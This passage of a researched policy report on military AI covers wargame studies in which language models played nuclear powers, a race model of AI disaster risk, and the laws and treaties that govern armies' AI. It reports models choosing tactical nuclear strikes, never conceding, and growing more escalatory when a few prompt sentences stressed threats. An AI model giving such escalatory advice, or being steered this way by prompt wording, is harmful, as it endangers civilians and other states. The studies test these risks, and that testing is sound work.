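In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

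In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves, so threats rarely worked. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2.

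The game's design encouraged some of this. One side's leader was risk-tolerant, some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", and every game had a winner. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of the rest of the scenario.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of answers, but chose to threaten it in 8 to 22 per cent.

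The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The pressure to win and the memory of earlier moves could account for much of the remaining difference.

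The inconsistency may matter more to an officer than the average. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint either.

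In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) think alarm about escalation by these models is premature. They ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. Adding a prompt to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and its nuclear actions to zero. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 per cent. These changes are easy to make, and an army that uses such models should try them. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, with ten runs for each change, and did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model escalate less, a careless or hostile prompt might make it escalate more. Jensen and colleagues found that sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible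 strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models significantly more likely to choose a nuclear option.

These three experiments cannot estimate the chance that a model would help to start a real war. In a real crisis, officers can consult allies, ask for more intelligence or ignore the software, and none of the experiments compared the models with people playing under the same rules. The experiments do show that a model's advice can change with a deadline, a few sentences in the prompt or a second attempt at the same scenario. An army can test for such changes before its crisis staff use the model.

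### When fielding early pays

A simple inequality captures the argument from competition. A state fields a system early when

A > p × C.

A is the advantage a state expects from fielding a system now instead of after more testing, p is the chance of a serious failure that the extra testing would have prevented, and C is the harm from that failure, in the same units as A.

Suppose A is 10 and p is 10 per cent. A failure would cause losses of 80 to the state's own forces and a further 70 to civilians and other states.

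| Situation | A | p × C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state counts only its own losses | 10 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | Field early |
| It counts everyone's losses | 10 | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | Keep testing |
| It counts everyone's losses, but its rival is fielding early | 18 | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | Field early |

The second row shows why an army's own judgement of risk is a poor guide when its mistakes mostly kill other people. In the third row, the rival's haste raises A because the state must avoid falling behind. This is the best argument for speed, since even a conscientious government may find that waiting is worse.

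With the same numbers, both sides can lose. Suppose a state loses 18 if only its rival has the system, and neither has an advantage if both have it. If both field the system early, each loses an average of 8 to its own failures and gains nothing. Neither would lose anything if both waited, but a state that waited alone would lose 18, so each has a reason to hurry. An agreement to wait would help both if each could check that the other was keeping to it, which gives the US–China talks on AI a practical purpose.

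Officials can misjudge every term in this calculation. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* questioned the assumption that a lead in technology automatically becomes a military advantage, and in Ukraine even real advantages fade within months. The chance of failure, p, is also unknown until someone tests the system. If p might be 5 per cent or 30 per cent, the state's own expected loss is 4 or 24, and a short trial that distinguished the two could change the decision. Such a trial is more valuable when a failure would do more harm. If bad advice in a nuclear crisis caused a loss of 1 million on the same scale, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it would mean an expected loss of 100, more than five times the advantage of 18.

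Competition can therefore justify less testing of a drone module whose failures do little harm and are easy to notice. It is a much weaker reason to rush software that selects people as targets or advises on escalation, because most of the harm from a failure would fall on others or be too great for any likely advantage to outweigh.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful competitors would be if the first to build a very powerful AI won everything. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the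 enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The loss is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

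If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster. Staying second is worth s(1 − e), where e is the share of a safe outcome's value that a team loses if its rival wins. The two options are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader were any safer, the runner-up would do better by overtaking. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore sets its safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

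The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Competitors | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, while adding teams makes it more dangerous in this example. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also adds to the danger, because a leading team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. Total ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than each team knowing only its own or every team knowing them all. But when both μ and e are low, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

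Several of the model's assumptions fit military AI badly. No state wins a drone war by inventing one module first, so the prize for being first is smaller and gives states less reason to take risks. The model also treats safety only as a delay, but an army that finds out why its detector fails in snow becomes both safer and stronger. These differences make the model too pessimistic about most military software. It is too optimistic, however, in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. In a real conflict, the weaker side's careless system could also bomb a school or misread a radar. The model also leaves out harm to people who are not competing.

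The finding about information concerns capabilities, so it gives states no reason to hide how they test their systems or who controls them. But it suggests that intelligence reports about a rival's progress can do harm even when accurate. A false report that a rival was close behind would presumably have the same effect, and officials who want a larger budget have a reason to believe it.

### Is the rival careless?

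The available evidence does not establish that China will field AI without much concern for reliability, as the argument for haste often assumes. The Chinese military writers in Sam Bresnick's review had doubts about trusting AI in war. Jensen and colleagues note that China is also among seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Security experts from China and the United States have called for limits on AI in military systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

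This is weak evidence of caution in practice. An officer who writes that AI is untrustworthy may want more testing, more money for his institute or a person working alongside the system. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) may ignore him, as American commanders sometimes ignore American experts. Outsiders have some of the PLA's purchasing records but cannot see how many trials a system must pass, how often it fails, or whether the PLA has ever withdrawn one for being unreliable. The behaviour of Chinese language models does not settle the question either. In the benchmark, the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often, while ERNIE, also Chinese, chose them least often. Nobody has shown that the PLA uses the versions tested.

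American planners therefore have to guess p and A for a rival whose test results they cannot see. Chinese planners know a little more, because Hegseth's strategy is public, including his instruction to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment". If they believe him, they will conclude that the United States is hurrying and that they have less time to test their own systems. The Pentagon could weaken that conclusion by publishing the tests that its targeting software must pass, which would reveal more about its precautions than about its capabilities.

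## Which laws and agreements apply to military AI?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law on AI safety, but it does not apply to an army's targeting software. Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI that a public body or private company sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Firms that sell software for ranking job applicants, by contrast, must follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

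### Why the AI Act leaves armies out

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exclusion. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and defence already comes under international law, which the preamble calls "the more appropriate legal framework" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*). The first reason is strong, since few governments would let an EU regulator inspect the error rate of a missile's guidance system. The second is weaker, because the law of war governs whom a commander may attack but does not require a software company to check its training data or keep records of errors, as the AI Act does for high-risk civilian systems.

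Critics have mostly objected that the exclusion's boundary is unclear. ECNL (2022), a European group that defends civil society organisations, asked whether a draft of the exclusion covered systems that a company develops on its own initiative to sell to armies, and whether it covered peacekeeping. The final wording settles the first question by exempting anything sold exclusively for military use. Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, argues that the exclusion fits badly with EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, if software monitors a railway station after a bomb threat, an intelligence service could classify this as national security and the police could classify it as public security.

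The word "exclusively" matters most for a model with both civilian and military uses. Suppose a company sells the same image model to a motorway operator and an army. The company must meet whatever duties the Act imposes on the civilian product, but the Act does not regulate the army's use of the model to look for missile launchers. If the police borrow the army's version to watch a demonstration, the Act applies to that use. The army may therefore get a better-documented model than a purely military supplier would provide. But the documents will describe how well the model recognises traffic, and the Act does not require anyone to test whether it mistakes timber lorries for launchers.

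Other civil AI laws have similar gaps. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts certain systems that serve only defence or national security. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence, and China's rules on generative AI exclude the army's own systems. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, even if they also supply the Pentagon, but its definition of such risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

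### What the law of war requires

Armies still have to obey other rules, but few of these both bind them and clearly cover decision-support software.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Does it cover decision support? | Who can check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war on attacks | Yes, every state | Yes, however staff chose the target | Courts and investigators, usually after the attack |
| Legal review of new weapons (Article 36) | Yes, but not the United States or Israel | Open to argument | No outside body |
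| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons | No | No | Nobody |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | No | Yes | Nobody |
| Instrument on autonomous weapons, planned for 2028 | Undecided | Not on its present mandate | Undecided |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | Nobody |
| Summit declaration, 2026 | No | Yes | Nobody |
| US–Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | No | Only for the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
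| US–Chinese dialogue and understanding, 2026 | No | Unclear | Neither state has announced a method |
| US defence act for 2026 | Yes, the Pentagon | Yes, if enough people use the system | Congress |
| US defence bills for 2027 | Not yet law | Partly | Congress |

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Under the rule of distinction, an army may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality rules out attacks that would do excessive civilian harm. Under the rule of precautions, commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

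Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules in detail. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept the three basic rules as customary law, which binds every state. The rules apply to the people who plan and order an attack, so a commander cannot avoid them by saying Maven recommended the target.

AI may change the duty of precaution most, because better tools make more checks feasible. If software can compare every target with recent images overnight, a commander who hits a school like the one in Minab will find it much harder to argue that nobody could have checked. Time pressure is a poor excuse for a headquarters that chose the date of its own first strike, though it is a reasonable one for a crew facing a salvo of missiles.

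The Protocol also requires staff to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In the invented district where 16 per cent of flagged people were combatants, an army could hardly attack someone lawfully just because the software had flagged him. But the law does not specify how certain an officer must be, so developers have no legal percentage to aim for.

Outsiders struggle to check any of this because the military holds most of the evidence. The UN mission on Iran could examine missile fragments and satellite images of Minab, but it could not make the Pentagon release its own report.

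### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain and China are bound by the treaty. The United States is not a party and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

It is debatable whether the duty to review covers decision-support systems. A lawyer could argue that Lavender was a new method of warfare because it changed how an army found people to attack. A government that wanted to avoid a review could call it an intelligence database. The treaty prescribes no review procedure and does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders seldom learn which interpretation a government has adopted.

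Software updates complicate legal review even for a government that carries it out willingly. A lawyer who approves an artillery shell can assume that the ten-thousandth will behave like the first. Suppose instead that she approves a detector that mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher. An update for winter then helps it find many more real launchers but doubles that error rate to one in 100. The army would probably consider the update an improvement, but the lawyer's approval depended on the old error rate.

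Reviewing every update in full would be slow. Hegseth's counter-drone memo gives lawyers 10 days for a review, so a weapon updated 12 times a year would need 120 days of review. A more practical method would be to approve limits in advance, such as a maximum error rate on each kind of terrain, and repeat the legal review only when a new version exceeds them. This would work only if the army tested every version and used test images that resembled conditions in the war it was fighting. The method would not suit AI agents, which can change even between versions.

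### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

UN negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group open to all parties had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. This wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same draft as those that opposed one.

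The draft became less demanding in some respects. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records complaints in early 2026 that the draft no longer contained previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The loss would matter to test engineers, who can measure a weapon's reliability more easily than whether a human has enough control over it. The group negotiating the draft adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript.

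The treaty's review conference, held every five years, met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what came next. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarises reports by Reuters, Newsweek and others, says the chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

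The compromise kept the chair's 2028 deadline for an instrument but replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" because some delegations rejected the original word. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The campaigners have reason to worry because the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a binding text in 2028, as it could in 2026.

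Diplomats told the Guardian that, among the opponents, Russia had deliberately wasted time on procedure, while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. The newsletter also notes that the Guardian lists France and Germany among the countries resisting a binding law, but NPR lists them among those demanding a strict timetable for one. Ukraine supported or was willing to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, although few armies have more to lose from limits on drones that finish attacks on their own.

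The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. The United States voted for that resolution but opposed the next one, in 2025. In the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 states supported a call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument. A different Assembly resolution, passed by 159 votes to 2 in December 2024, affirms that international law applies to all military AI, including decision support.

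The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would avoid the veto, but the largest producers would probably stay out. A treaty might still discourage other countries from buying the weapons. Even a strict treaty would probably not cover Maven or Lavender, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons.

### Voluntary declarations

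In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It calls for testing throughout a system's life, training that reduces automation bias, and a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. It explicitly covers decision support, and its definition of military AI is broad enough to include payroll software. The declaration is not legally binding, and it created no body to monitor whether governments comply.

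The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain have produced similar texts, which the major powers have supported less over time. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries including the United States accepted a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed a list of 20 principles. Britain signed, but the United States and China declined. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourage risk assessments and thorough testing. Most armies could accept them without changing much, so the United States seems to object more to international commitments in general than to any particular test.

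### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is narrow, because a human would still be making that decision if an officer asked a language model whether an attack was under way, believed a wrong answer and recommended a launch.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI, with a meeting due by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). If a software fault sent an American drone towards a Chinese ship, for example, the United States could use the channel to explain at once that nobody had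 ordered an attack, though China would have to decide whether to believe it.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

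Both armies could keep this promise without changing anything. People ordered the American strikes on Iran, including the one on the school in Minab, so a human was "involved" in all of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

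Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Monitoring would be difficult even with goodwill. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer spent 20 minutes or two seconds on an approval, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. Tamper-proof logs of who approved what would help, but neither army is likely to show its logs to the other. The talks could start with something easier, such as exchanging definitions of a "major military operation".

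### What Congress requires of the Pentagon

Congress can pass binding rules and demand evidence that the Pentagon follows them. It usually does this through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual law on defence policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) analyses the act for 2026, which contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI.

Section 1533 is the most relevant provision for targeting software. It requires a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write a standard framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models, and it requires the Pentagon to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so Maven should easily qualify. The law covers decision support, which Directive 3000.09 does not.

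The act sets no standard for how well a system must perform, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that it leaves key terms undefined. It may also exclude some of the most dangerous software. A targeting tool that 40 people use at a special forces headquarters would fall below the threshold, although it might choose more sensitive targets than any other. The timetable is also slow. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for new commercial models, it could go through about two dozen rounds of updates between the act's passage and the first assessment deadline.

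Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days if it waives the senior review of autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver and its expected length. Basumallik and colleagues note that this leaves a loophole, because officials do not have to send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected. An earlier act requires yearly reports to Congress until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and fielded. Congress should therefore eventually learn how strict the reviews are, even if the public does not.

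Other sections are less certain to have an effect. One requires security standards for AI suppliers, but the Pentagon must weigh the benefits against "slowing down" development. Another creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for much more advanced AI, with a report due on 31 January 2027. At the end of June there was no public sign that the committee existed, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it.

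### The bills for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for 2027 would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including the directive's two reviews. The bill is also meant to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more concrete, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. If inspectors could read these records, they could compare the time an officer spent on each approval with the number of mistakes.

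The committee would have the independent test office check performance. Hegseth has already cut that office's staff, and this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The office may then lack the staff time to do the tests the law would require.

The House version requires less. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, which must include procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. It would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in decision support as well as weapons, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. An amendment on the House Rules Committee (2026) website would list systems "selecting, recommending, or engaging targets" without human control among the risks to address. The word "recommending" would cover software like Maven,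 but it is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026, soon after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The bill would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision. It allows temporary waivers, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. The last two limits closely resemble those Anthropic wanted in its contract.

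NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported in June that Senator Slotkin expected the Senate committee to include her bill in the main defence bill. According to Liang, the committee instead largely followed a bill by two other Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's version kept a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but its protection against domestic surveillance is less specific than in the rival bills. It also leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. In her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), Slotkin claimed credit for the "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's AI, but she voted against the bill because of its cost and the war in Iran.

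The same disagreements held up the bill in the full Senate, where a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July with 50 in favour and 46 against. The House passed its version eight days later by 219 to 206. Congressional staff began reconciling the two texts in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, described a final act as still likely but forecast no vote before December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. If the present Congress has not passed the act by then, its bills will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.
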